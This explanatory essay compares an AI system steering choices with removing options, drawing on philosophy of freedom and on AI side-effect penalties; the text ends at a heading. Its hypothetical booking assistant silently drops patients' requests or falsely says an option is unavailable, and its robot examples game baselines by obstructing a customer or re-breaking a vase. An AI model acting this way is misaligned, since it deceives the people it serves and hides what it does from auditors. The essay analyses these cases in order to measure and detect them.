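# Changing the Odds or Removing Options: Two Forms of AI Influence on Human Choice

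## What is the difference between changing the odds and removing an option?

An AI system can influence a person's decision in two ways. It can make some choices more likely while leaving all of them available, or it can take some of them away. Many decisions now involve AI systems that can do either. Search engines order the pages a person might read, social media feeds order posts, hospital software checks the drugs a doctor prescribes, and chat assistants answer questions about which treatment to have. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued about the distinction between these two kinds of influence since the early 2000s, mostly with governments and employers in mind, and much of the vocabulary comes from their debate.

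### Terms

An *option* is something a person could do or bring about in a given situation, and the *choice set* is all the options open to that person at one time. *Choice architecture* is how those options are presented to the person: their order, their wording, the effort each one takes, and the default, which is what happens if the person does nothing.

*Steering* is influence that changes how likely a person is to take each option without changing the choice set. *Removal* is influence that takes an option out of the choice set. A cafeteria manager steers customers by moving the cake to the back of the counter, and removes an option by no longer stocking cake.

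The best-known kind of steering is the *nudge*. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined it as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. They added that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level is therefore a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Sunstein (2016) wrote more briefly in *Do People Like Nudges?* that nudges "steer people in certain directions" and preserve their freedom of choice.

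Steering covers more than nudging. A tax on sugary drinks counts as steering because it leaves every drink available, but it isn't a nudge because it changes the price. Honest arguments and lies also steer people. Only some steering is manipulation, which is roughly influence that works by corrupting or exploiting how a person decides.

In *Expanding the Nudge*, the philosopher Kalle Grill (2014) distinguishes nudging, which is designing the context of a choice, from "jolting", which is designing its content. His example is a set of vending machines in a Stockholm subway station, from which he bought more sweets than he wanted to. Putting the less unhealthy products at eye level or showing the calories would be a nudge, while removing the sweets or the machines would be a jolt. Jolting is broader than removing options because it also includes adding them.

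### Three everyday pairs

A system that handles a large amount of material can rank an item low or filter it out. Meta does both on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Taking action* describes a policy of "remove, reduce and inform", under which the company takes down posts that break its rules, lowers the distribution of other problematic posts, including some that fall just short of the standard for removal, and sometimes adds a warning to posts that are sensitive or misleading. A reader who looks for a reduced post can still find it, but most readers will not know it exists.

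Whether filtering counts as removing an option depends on the set of options in question. A web page that a search engine leaves out of its results still exists at its own address, but users cannot reach it from the results. For a user with no other way of hearing about the page, leaving it out is hardly different from removing it from the web.

The other two pairs are familiar from the software doctors use to order drugs and tests. Much of this software follows fixed rules, but anyone designing an AI assistant for the same screen faces the same decisions, such as whether to recommend an action or grey out the alternatives. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, a review of 27 studies, includes three about hospitals that had removed an order, such as a laboratory test, from the clinician's screen or list. The existing classification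 had no category for these cases, so the reviewers added one called "restriction of choice". Removal led to fewer laboratory tests and lower spending, as the hospitals intended, but these results don't show whether any patient went without a test they needed.

The remaining decision is whether to warn or to block. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes a soft-stop, which usually only requires the user to acknowledge an alert before continuing, from a hard-stop, which prevents a potentially dangerous order. Soft-stops are easy to ignore. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96% of drug safety alerts. But the same review describes an alert close to a hard-stop that caused clinically important delays to treatment.

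### Where steering ends

Many obstacles are stronger than a warning but weaker than a block. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a laboratory that required doctors to telephone if they wanted to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They called for only 3% of the alerts. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 49 to 96% for drug alerts, because many duplicate orders are mistakes that a doctor is glad to drop. Still, a small inconvenience seems able to prevent most of the choices that a ban would prevent, even though the option remains available.

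Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge excludes significant incentives and requires that the nudge be easy to avoid. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch add that a nudge must not make alternatives take appreciably more time or trouble. Grill doubts that a burden can be small enough to leave freedom unaffected. He knows of no principled threshold below which burdens stop counting, and he points out that many small ones add up. He borrows a phrase from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that adding a burden to an option replaces it with a "burdened counterpart."

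Grill also describes a case in which the obstacle that takes more effort to get around seems better. A park has a safe path and a dangerous path with a finer view, and the ranger's hut can stand in only two places. In one, it hides the safe path, and 11 of 100 hikers take the dangerous path, ten of them through inattention. In the other, it blocks the direct way to the dangerous path, and only one determined hiker makes the long detour to reach it. Hiding the safe path puts ten more people at risk, but it qualifies as a nudge because hikers can avoid its effect by glancing at the map. Blocking the dangerous path doesn't qualify, because the detour takes too much effort.

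The simplest rule is to count an option as removed only when a person who tries to take it cannot succeed. Anything short of that is steering, however strong. By this rule, the hut steers the hikers in either position, and the telephone call steers the doctors. Some steering will be nearly as effective as removal, which is one reason to look at how many people change their choice as well as at the form of the influence.

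### Two kinds of probability

A natural way to describe steering is to say that it changes "outcome probabilities". The phrase runs together two quantities. The *choice probability* is the chance that a person takes an option, or the share of similar people who do. The *success probability* is the chance that a person who tries to take the option succeeds. Multiplying them gives the share of people who end up with the option:

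share who end up with it = choice probability × success probability

Suppose patients with the same condition ask an AI assistant about three options: surgery, medication, or waiting, which means regular check-ups and treatment only if the condition gets worse. Patients can book only through the assistant. When it presents the options evenly, 50% of patients choose surgery, 30% medication and 20% waiting (these figures are invented). "Success" here means that patients get the option they chose, whether or not it works.

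Suppose the share of patients who wait falls from 20% to 5%. At least three kinds of influence could cause this drop.

| Influence on waiting | Choose to wait | Succeed, of those who choose it | End up waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Persuasion: the assistant argues against waiting | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Friction: a long form and a call to the clinic | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Hidden obstruction: most requests go missing | 20% | 25% | 5% |

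Persuasion changes the choice probability but not the success probability, since anyone who still wants to wait after hearing the argument can do so. Friction can change both, because the form deters some patients from choosing to wait, while others start it and give up. Hidden obstruction lowers only the success probability, so 15% of all patients ask to wait but get something else.

A hospital that recorded only final treatments would see 5% in all three cases. It could tell the cases apart only if it also recorded what the patients had asked for.

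Removal sets the success probability to zero. Its effect on the choice probability depends on what people know. Few patients will ask for check-ups if the assistant announces that it no longer books them, but 20% may keep asking if it silently drops their requests. The assistant could also falsely tell patients that waiting is unavailable, while still booking the check-ups for anyone who insisted. This is steering by the definitions above, since the option remains open, but patients who believe the lie will experience it as removal.

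### How much each form changes

Starting from the even presentation, with shares of 50, 30 and 20%, the assistant could change in two ways. In the first, it steers people toward surgery by listing that option first, describing it warmly and mentioning waiting last. In the second, it stops booking check-ups and says so, but still describes surgery and medication evenly.

| | Surgery | Medication | Waiting |
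|---|---|---|---|
| Even presentation | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Steering toward surgery | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Removal of waiting | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

The figures for removal assume that the patients who would have waited split between surgery and medication in the same ratio as everybody else, 50 to 30. The smallest proportion of patients who must have switched treatment is half the sum of the changes in the shares. This is (30 + 15 + 15) / 2, or 30%, for steering and (12.5 + 7.5 + 20) / 2, or 20%, for removal. In this example, steering changed more patients' treatment than removal did, even though it left every option open.

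The result is easy to reverse, because the form of an influence does not determine the size of its effect. Steering that moved the shares only to 52, 29 and 19% would change the treatment of 2% of patients, while removing surgery would change it for 50%. If the remaining options keep their relative appeal, removal affects exactly the people who would have chosen the missing option, so its effect depends on how popular that option was. The effect of steering depends on how well the steering works.

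The assumption that the rest divide as before is convenient but may well be false. Patients who want to wait are probably wary of surgery, and all of them might move to medication, leaving 50% choosing surgery, 50% medication and none waiting. Removal would still change the treatment of 20% of patients. But it might also change how people see the remaining options. Grill notes that seemingly rational people may prefer A to B when only those two are on offer, but B to A when C is also available. In his imagined cafeteria, a customer who would have picked the least healthy of six desserts picks the third healthiest once the two healthiest are gone, because it now seems the virtuous choice without being too dull. If losing the option to wait also led 5% of patients to switch from medication to surgery, removal would change the treatment of 25%.

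Google's AI Overviews show how AI can have a large effect on people's choices without removing any options. These machine-written summaries appear above many search results, and the links remain on the page underneath. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 American adults for a month. The users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages with one. Part of the gap could reflect the kinds of query for which Google shows summaries, although it remained when the researchers controlled for query length and wording.

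Agarwal (2026) provides firmer evidence from an experiment that randomly assigned users of a browser extension to ordinary Google Search or to a version without the AI summaries. Where summaries appeared, they cut clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches that ended without any click by 34.5%. Some users no doubt stopped clicking because they already had their answer. But Agarwal and Sen report in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, based on the same experiment with more than 1,000 users, that the summaries did not make search more satisfying.

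The medical example is also close to current practice. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that has not burst. The hospital's specialists had recommended observation in 49 cases and intervention in 18. When the researchers rewrote the cases in the patient's voice, all three models recommended surgical clipping less often. When the patient also expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude declined to commit to a recommendation in 13 of the 67 cases. The study measured advice, not what patients then did, so it cannot supply real shares for the table. But it suggests that an assistant's lean toward one treatment can shift without anyone deciding that it should.

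### What else can differ

Besides size, both steering and removal can vary in how visible they are, how reversible they are and whose interests they serve. Anyone can see that a greyed-out button removes an option, but a user can't notice a search result that never appeared. A warning label steers people visibly, while few people think about how the order of a list steers them. Seeing an influence may not weaken it much. Grill cites an experiment in which George Loewenstein and colleagues told people, just before they chose, that a default had already been set for them, and the default still worked about as well.

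An influence and the choice it leads to can differ in whether they are reversible. The clinic can make waiting an option again tomorrow, and a patient who took medication in the meantime may be able to stop. Steering leaves every option open at the moment of choice, but it can lead a person to a choice that permanently rules some of them out. For example, a patient whom the assistant steered into surgery cannot undo the operation.

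The assistant might favour surgery in the patient's interest, because similar patients do better with it, or in the hospital's interest, because it has empty operating theatres. The shares would be 80, 15 and 5% in both cases. Thaler and Sunstein recommend that nudges make people "better off, as judged by themselves", but their definition doesn't require it, so a nudge can also serve the hospital. Grill suspects that much of the unease about hidden influence is really a worry about serving someone else's agenda, and he thinks this worry applies equally to removing options.

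Two questions about the form of influence remain. If size, visibility, reversibility and purpose are the same, is it more acceptable to change a person's odds or to remove an option? And which of the two can an auditor, someone who checks from outside what a system does to its users, more easily detect and measure? For the three treatments, the first question is whether a split of 80, 15 and 5% is easier to defend than a missing option, and the second is what records an outsider would need to notice either one.

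## What does a person lose when an option disappears or becomes unlikely?

A patient who can no longer choose to wait has clearly lost something, but it is harder to say what a patient has lost when waiting is still available and an AI assistant has talked most people out of it. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to measure such losses, usually as losses of freedom. These measures disagree, partly because some treat an option as either available or unavailable, while others allow degrees of availability.

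### Counting options

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) takes the simpler approach of treating an option as either in the choice set or outside it. It proposes three axioms for ranking choice sets by how much freedom they offer. Under the no-choice axiom, any two single-option sets offer equal freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose. Under monotonicity, two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. Under independence, adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

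Together, the axioms allow sets of options to be ranked only by how many options they contain, even though each axiom looks harmless on its own. In the treatment example, the no-choice axiom implies that a patient who can only have medication is exactly as free as one who can only wait. If both gain the option of surgery, they remain equally free by independence, so surgery and medication tie with surgery and waiting. The same reasoning makes every pair of treatments tie with every other pair. By monotonicity, medication and waiting together offer more freedom than medication alone. Independence preserves this ranking when surgery is added to both sets, so all three treatments offer more freedom than surgery and medication. Repeating these steps gives the ranking for sets of any size.

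On this measure, removing any one treatment takes away one of every patient's three options, while steering takes away none. Removing the option to wait would therefore be worse than steering patients toward surgery, even though the steering changed more patients' treatment.

Pattanaik and Xu didn't recommend the result, and they called counting a "naive principle". The obvious objection is that a trivial option counts as much as a vital one. If a clinic stopped performing surgery and began offering its tablets in a second colour, its patients would still have three options. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Côté, 2021) recounts a similar objection from the economist Amartya Sen, who held that a person with interesting options gains no freedom from also having the option of being beheaded at dawn.

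Independence is probably the problematic axiom, because it doesn't account for how similar the options are. Suppose one patient can only have surgery on Tuesday and another can only wait. If both gain the option of surgery on Wednesday, the first patient has two nearly identical options, while the second has a real choice between surgery and waiting. Independence still requires ranking the two patients' sets of options equally.

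Attempts to fix the counting method also have problems. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested in 1982 that an option should count only if a reasonable person could prefer it to the others. This excludes the beheading, but Côté points out an absurd consequence. If the clinic began to offer a cure so good that every reasonable patient had to prefer it, the other treatments would stop counting, and patients would lose all their freedom of choice by gaining a cure. Others have tried to take variety into account. Under one natural rule, an option adds more freedom to a set the more it differs from the most similar option already there. Martin van Hees proved that no consistent ranking can follow this rule when there are four or more options in all.

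Counting a person's options also leaves out whether other people removed any. The philosopher Hillel Steiner divides the number of actions open to a person by that number plus the number that other people prevent. A patient left with two treatments after her clinic withdraws the option of waiting scores 2/3, while a patient who has the same two treatments but was never denied a third option scores 2/2. This seems to capture part of what people resent about having an option removed. Like the simple count, though, the score depends on how finely one divides the options. Waiting with a check-up every three months and waiting with one every six months could count as one option or two.

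### Valuing a set by its best member

The opposite approach is to value a set of options only by its best one. The economist James Foster describes this rule in *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010) and shows that it and simple counting are both special cases of a more general ranking.

If only the best option matters, a person loses nothing when an option they weren't going to choose is removed. Of every 100 patients in the running example, 80 would have chosen surgery or medication anyway, so they lose nothing when waiting is removed. The other 20 lose the difference in value between waiting and whatever they have instead. If loss is measured by counting options instead, all 100 patients lose the same amount.

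The rule assumes that people take their best option. Steering doesn't change which treatment is best for a patient, so the value of the choice set stays the same even if the assistant persuades the patient to choose a worse one. A measure of that loss has to include what the patient ends up with as well as what was available.

### Why options that nobody takes can matter

People often pay for options they may never use, such as the right to a refund on a ticket. The economist David Kreps (1979) explained why in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. In the usual illustration, a diner picks a restaurant now and a dish later. If the diner isn't sure what they will feel like eating, they have a reason to prefer the longer menu, even if they will order only one dish.

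Kreps started from preferences between menus and assumed that a longer menu is never worse. He also assumed that if adding some dishes to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger version of that menu brings none either. He proved that a person whose preferences meet these conditions acts as if uncertain about their own future tastes, and values each menu as follows:

worth of a menu = average, over possible future tastes, of the worth of its best option under each taste

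If there is only one possible future taste, this is the same as the best-member rule. If there are several, an option that is unlikely to be the favourite can still raise the average. So a patient who is nearly certain to prefer medication may lose a little when the clinic stops offering check-ups.

People's information can change as well as their tastes. A patient may know exactly what they want but not yet know how their illness will develop. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) study irreversible decisions that people make before the relevant information arrives. They show that someone who treats the average expected outcome as certain will commit too readily. Waiting has an advantage even for people who don't mind risk.

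Suppose a patient's condition has an even chance of getting worse within a year, and a check-up at the end of the year will show whether it has. Leaving medication aside, the patient can either have surgery now or wait and decide after the check-up. Each plan is worth the following to the patient, on an invented scale from 0 to 100.

| Plan | If the condition gets worse | If it stays stable | Average |
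|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery now | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Wait, then have surgery whatever the check-up shows | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Wait, and never have surgery | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Wait, then have surgery only if the condition has worsened | 70 | 100 | 85 |

A patient who had to settle everything today could not use the last plan, and would do best to have surgery now. Being able to decide after the check-up raises the value of waiting from 65 to 85, which makes waiting the best choice. Economists call this gain of 20 points the quasi-option value, a form of option value that comes from learning before committing.

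If the option to wait is removed, this patient loses 15 points, the difference between 85 and 70. Removing the option of surgery next year causes the same loss, because waiting would then be worth only 55 and the patient would have surgery now, which is worth 70. The patient had an even chance of never using the later surgery, but it was valuable because it made waiting safe.

The result depends on how accurate the check-up is. Suppose it catches only a share *q* of the cases that get worse, and patients whose cases it misses never have surgery. Waiting is then worth 55 + 30*q*, which is better than immediate surgery only if the check-up catches more than half of these cases. If it catches half or fewer, the patient would lose nothing if the option to wait were removed.

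Steering can cause a patient the same loss as removal. If an assistant persuades this patient to have surgery now, the patient also loses 15 points, even though they could have refused. In the running example, removal diverted 20 of every 100 patients from waiting and steering diverted 15. If all of them shared this patient's values and had surgery, the total loss would be 300 points from removal and 225 from steering. These totals exclude patients whom the assistant steered away from medication.

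Kreps, Arrow, Fisher and Henry all trace the value of an unchosen option to the chance that the person will want it later. Isaiah Berlin thought such an option mattered even without that chance. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he said that a person's freedom depends on which doors are open to them, and how many, whether or not they walk through. Otherwise, he argued, people could make themselves free by giving up their desires. A prisoner in a locked cell would be free if they no longer wanted to leave.

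Some philosophers doubt that unused options have this further value. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka argue that only particular freedoms matter, such as freedom of speech, because of what they let people do. Thomas Hurka disagrees, suggesting that part of the value of choosing lies in rejecting the alternatives. A patient who chooses medication over surgery or waiting has rejected two alternatives, which a patient offered only medication cannot do. This seems a good reason to want some alternatives, but a weaker reason to want any particular one. If a clinic withdraws a treatment, the stronger complaint is usually that some patients needed it or might have needed it later.

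### When an option is available only to a degree

Berlin wrote that freedom depends not only on how many options a person has but also on "how easy or difficult each of these possibilities is to actualize". Côté turned this remark into a measure, which he first published in *Weakness of will and the measurement of freedom* (2020). He gives each option a grade between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that the person would succeed in choosing it if they intended to. In the simplest version, a person's freedom is the sum of these grades.

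The grade is close to what the previous section called the success probability, but it starts from the person's intention, so both temptation and outside obstacles can lower it. In Côté's main example, Willy and Regina can each spend their evenings on job applications, logic problems, essays or drinking with friends. Both have resolved to work. Regina nearly always keeps her resolutions, while Willy usually gives in and goes out. They have the same options, so counting options makes them equally free. Côté thinks Willy is less free because his three work options are less accessible.

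He makes the same point with two recovering cocaine addicts, Perseus and Cassandra, who have equally strong wills and the same options. Perseus goes back to his old flat, where he keeps coming across reminders of the drug, and Cassandra moves to a part of town without them. She is more likely to succeed in staying clean, so by Côté's measure she is freer.

This measure can rise when an option disappears. Suppose Willy has a 40% chance of carrying out each of his three plans to work and is certain to go out if he intends to. His total is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1, or 2.2. If his friends leave town, he can no longer go out, but if his chance of carrying out each plan to work then rises to 90%, his total rises to 2.7. Kreps's assumption that a longer menu is never worse doesn't hold for people like Willy.

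A defender of counting could reply that all of Willy's options are still available, but less pleasant because working is a struggle. Côté answers that some people value the struggle, and that Willy is likely to fail whether he values it or not. A more radical reply is that people are free to do only what they are certain to succeed at, and are merely free to try everything else. But hardly anything is certain to succeed, so people would be free to do almost nothing. They would also all be equally free to try anything, even flying to Jupiter by flapping their arms.

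The measure also covers obstacles outside the person. Côté borrows an example from Michael Garnett in which someone wakes up in a padlocked room and doesn't know the combination. It is hard to say whether leaving is an option. Under Côté's measure, leaving is an option with a grade near zero, and the grade rises as the person rules out combinations.

The three ways of reducing waiting to 5% in the previous section now give different results. In the table below, surgery and medication always succeed, so each adds 1 to the graded total.

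| Influence on waiting | End up waiting | Number of options | Graded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| Persuasion | 5% | 3 | 3 |
| Friction | 5% | 3 | 2.5 |
| Hidden obstruction | 5% | 3 | 2.25 |
| Removal | 0% | 2 | 2 |

Counting options treats the first four cases alike, even though three quarters of the requests to wait go missing under hidden obstruction. The graded total puts hidden obstruction close to removal, which seems right. It also treats removal as the end of a scale, while the rule in the previous section drew a sharp line at the point where someone who tries cannot succeed.

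However, adding up grades can give the same total for different kinds of loss. If the assistant lost a third of all requests, whatever the treatment, each option would have a grade of 2/3 and the total would be 2, the same as after the removal of waiting. But patients would still have a chance of getting any treatment, and those whose requests were lost might succeed by asking again. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a commentary on the article, points out that a person with one fully accessible option can outrank someone with several barely accessible ones. For example, a single certain option scores 1, while three options with a grade of 0.3 each score 0.9. This is awkward for a measure of freedom of choice because the person with the higher score has no choice.

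The grades also leave out effort that doesn't change the result. If every patient who wanted to wait completed the long form, waiting would have a grade of 1, even though the form took each of them an afternoon. We can account for the afternoon by describing options as whole courses of action, as Côté and many others do. A mugger who demands your money or your life leaves you able to keep either one, but removes the option of keeping both. In the same way, the form removes the option of waiting and having the afternoon free. But then almost any friction removes some option, and whether an influence counts as steering or removal depends on how detailed the description is.

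Côté uses his measure to argue that nudges can reduce freedom or increase it. The "Save More Tomorrow" programme asked American employees to commit part of a future pay rise to their pensions before they received it. At the first company to try it, savings rose from 3.5 to 11.6% of pay. Côté thinks the programme made employees freer because it removed a temptation and left every choice open. He thinks the "Don't mess with Texas" campaign against littering may have reduced freedom, because it appealed to Texans' self-image and so created a desire that people might struggle to resist. Littering is a little odd as an example, since few people are determined to do it. The worry is more serious if a company uses the same method to sell people things they had decided not to buy.

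### Freedom as the chance of success

Braham (2004), in *Freedom, Power, and Success*, measures the freedom to do one particular thing, such as wait for treatment, instead of a person's freedom as a whole. His measure is also a conditional probability:

freedom to do something = probability that it happens, given that the person chooses it

Whether an action succeeds depends on other people, who each support or oppose it. Braham considers a society of four in which one member needs the consent of at least two of the other three. If each is equally likely to agree or refuse, independently of the others, four of the eight possible combinations contain enough support, so the member's freedom is 1/2. If all three had to agree, it would be 1/8.

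The example also shows that a person can be unfree even if no individual is preventing them. If all three refuse, none of them could free the fourth by relenting, because one consent isn't enough. Braham concludes that groups do the preventing. The same could happen to a patient whose request has to pass the assistant, the clinic and an insurer. If each independently approves 80% of requests, a rate that doesn't look alarming by itself, only about 51% get through all three.

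The probability has to be conditional on the person choosing the option. Under hidden obstruction, the assistant thwarts 15% of all patients. Suppose it also persuades most of the patients who would have asked to wait not to ask, so that only 1% of all patients still do. It now thwarts just 0.75% of all patients, but a patient who asks is no more likely to succeed than before. The overall rate of interference can therefore fall because fewer people attempt what the system blocks. Côté makes a similar objection to the philosopher Ian Carter, who discounts each option by the overall probability that someone will prevent it. Côté imagines an enemy who reads his mind and blocks whatever he intends to do. The enemy rarely has to block any particular action, but Côté can hardly do anything he wants.

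A 25% probability could mean different things for an individual patient. Each request might have a one in four chance of succeeding, or the assistant might always book check-ups for the quarter of patients with one insurer and never for the rest. Steiner, Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that a freedom either exists or doesn't, so a probability can show only that someone is "probably free", not that they are partly free. Braham largely accepts this and claims only that his number summarises the different ways a person might perform the action. The insurer rule seems worse for the patients it excludes, because asking again won't help them, but the average success rate is the same in both cases.

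Braham and Côté disagree about obstacles in a person's own mind. Braham treats freedom as a relation between people, so his measure leaves out phobias, depression and lack of awareness. By that measure, Willy is as free to work as Regina. Côté replies that other people can cause such obstacles, for example by waving cocaine in front of an addict or by using subliminal messages to create cravings. If someone has deliberately created a craving, it seems arbitrary to ignore it just because it is in the victim's mind.

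### The chance of interference or the power to interfere

Philip Pettit thinks we shouldn't measure freedom by a person's probability of success, which depends on how likely other people are to interfere. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily with their choices, even if that person never uses it. His standard example is a slave with a kind master, who may let the slave do anything. The slave may be as likely to succeed as a free person, but acts only with the master's permission.

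Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson (2007) defend the rival view in *Freedom from Fear*. *Being Free, Feeling Free*, a paper on race, gender and domination, summarises this view as saying that people are unfree in proportion to how likely interference is. The main argument for it is that interference is always possible, so if mere possibility made people unfree, nobody would be free. Even in a well-governed society, a police officer could go rogue or a stranger could attack someone in the street. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer also treat interference with a slave as a matter of likelihood, and accept that it is a contingent fact about the slave's situation.

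Pettit's reply, in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), builds on Berlin's example of the prisoner. He argues that if prisoners cannot free themselves by ceasing to want to leave, they cannot free themselves by charming the guard either. But the two cases seem different, because a charmed guard may open the door, while giving up the desire to leave has no effect on it. Goodin and Jackson could say that the prisoner who charms the guard is free to leave today but has no assurance of being free to leave tomorrow. Braham finds it counterintuitive to call a slave unfree to do what the master has permitted, but equally so to call the slave free when the permission could end at any moment.

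Sen uses the example of a disabled woman to show what each side can explain. At first she has no help, because gangs keep aid workers away. Then a charity sends helpers, and she can do what she wants as long as they keep coming. Finally she has the money to employ helpers herself and could replace any who left. The charity makes her freer by raising her chance of success, and she is better off still when she can pay because she no longer depends on others' goodwill. Côté agrees with Sen that one measure cannot capture both gains.

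Côté suggests making Pettit's idea a matter of degree by asking how much the world would have to change before the option disappeared. The master would only have to change his mind, whereas a free citizen might lose the same option only if courts and laws failed. Carter and Ronen Shnayderman object that a small change could kill anyone and so end all their options, which would make every option equally fragile. Côté responds by looking at how many different changes an option would survive, instead of the smallest change that would end it. Nobody is likely to put exact numbers on this, but it explains why a patient would prefer a clinic that is bound by contract to offer check-ups over one that could drop them on a whim.

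The dispute affects how the two views judge an assistant that only persuades. Every patient who asks to wait can do it, so the chance of interference with their requests is zero. But patients can book only through the assistant. If the hospital that runs it could withdraw check-ups at will, by Pettit's standard the patients became less free when the assistant became the only way to book, before it had steered anyone. Pettit also counts manipulation as interference, so his judgment depends on how the assistant persuades people too.

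### Hard to take, or easy and unwanted

So an option may have few takers because it is hard to take, like waiting when most requests go missing, or because it is easy to take but unwanted, like the tablets in an unpopular colour. Suppose the assistant's honest advice is so convincing that only one patient in 1,000 still chooses to wait, and that patient gets the check-ups without difficulty. Counting, Côté's grades and Braham's measure all show no loss. This seems right, since otherwise any good argument against a bad option would make people less free by making that option unpopular. Measures of reachability in AI research also concern what can still happen, not what people usually choose.

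Recording what patients ask for helps tell the two cases apart, but the patients who ask may be unusually determined. The 50% success rate under friction leaves out patients the form deterred. If those patients would have been less persistent, a typical patient's chance of success is below 50%. A fairer test would be to ask randomly chosen people to try to take the option and record how many succeed.

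Even that test would miss people who don't know the option exists. A patient who has never heard of waiting might book it easily if asked to, but will never intend to. By Braham's measure, which excludes lack of awareness, this patient has lost nothing. Côté's measure doesn't help much more, since it starts from an intention the patient doesn't have. Hiding the option from this patient is hardly different from removing it, as with a web page that a search engine leaves out.

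Persuasion raises a further difficulty because it changes people's intentions. Suppose 20 of 100 patients open the assistant intending to wait, and it talks 15 of them out of it. The five who still intend to wait all succeed, so the success probability is 100% if we count only patients who intend to wait after the conversation. If we count everyone who intended to wait beforehand, it is five of 20, or 25%, the same as for hidden obstruction. The later intention is surely the right one to use for a patient who heard a good reason and changed their mind. But a patient whom the assistant frightened or wore down is more like Willy, who also intended one thing and did another. The right intention to use therefore depends on how the assistant changed the patient's mind, which the success probability doesn't measure.

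## How do AI researchers measure what a system has closed off?

AI researchers developed several measures of lost options to stop robots from causing needless damage. Many robots learn by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gets a numerical reward for good results. If the reward depends only on crossing a room quickly, the robot isn't penalized for breaking a vase in its way. Nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break, so researchers looked for a general penalty for making things impossible. Others wanted a general measure of how much an agent, meaning anything that acts, can influence its surroundings.

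The same formulas apply to the patients choosing between surgery, medication and waiting. For simplicity, this example assumes every patient gets the treatment they choose. As before, steering changes the shares from 50, 30 and 20% to 80, 15 and 5%, while removing the option to wait changes them to 62.5, 37.5 and 0%.

### Reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how readily an agent can get from one state of the world, *x*, to another, *y*:

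R(*x*; *y*) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any way of acting achieves

Here N is the number of steps from *x* to *y*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, R is the highest chance of ever reaching *y*. A smaller γ lowers the score of slow routes. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away scores 0.9 and a state six steps away scores 0.53.

The obvious penalty is the difficulty of getting back to some baseline state, or 1 − R. But a robot that has broken one vase can never restore the original state, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking another 99 vases adds nothing. *Relative reachability* avoids this problem by taking every state into account:

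loss = average, over all states *s*, of max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(current state; *s*), 0)

Each broken vase now adds to the loss, because it puts more states out of reach.

For the patients, suppose the states are the three treatments and γ is 1. Steering leaves all three fully reachable, so the loss is 0. Removing the option to wait lowers its reachability from 1 to 0, so the average loss is 1/3. This is the counting rule expressed as the share of options lost, and it depends just as much on how finely one divides the options.

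With discounting, the measure captures some friction. If γ is 0.9 and a long form means that choosing to wait takes six steps instead of one, the average loss is (0.9 − 0.53) / 3, or about 0.12. But R is calculated for the best possible way of acting, so it doesn't account for patients who start the form and give up.

Applying the measure to people raises a more serious difficulty. In the original formula, the robot tries to reach each state. An assistant that silently stops booking check-ups could start again tomorrow, so waiting is still reachable for the assistant, and by the formula it has closed off almost nothing. To get a loss of 1/3, we have to calculate what the patient can reach while the assistant continues not to book check-ups.

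### The choice of baseline

Measuring what a system has closed off requires a baseline for comparison. One natural choice is the robot's starting state, but this gives the robot a reason to interfere with other people. Krakovna and her colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the robot can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. An assistant with this baseline would likewise have a reason to obstruct surgery, since an operation can't be undone.

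A second baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot no longer has a reason to intervene. But suppose the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so every moment it stays intact counts as a deviation from the baseline. The robot does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt to break.

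The *stepwise inaction* baseline fixes this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. The method includes delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the robot puts it on the belt, by projecting what would happen in both cases if the robot then stayed idle. In small simulated worlds, agents that used relative reachability with this baseline did not interfere or undo their own work, and they took the size of the damage into account.

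Doing nothing is a poor baseline for the clinic, though. Patients can book only through the assistant, so if it did nothing, they couldn't have any treatment. Against that baseline, an assistant that offers two treatments has closed off nothing. The loss of 1/3 comes from comparing it with an assistant that books all three. Patients are presumably entitled to expect all three, but that is a judgment that can't be derived from a formula.

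### Attainable utility

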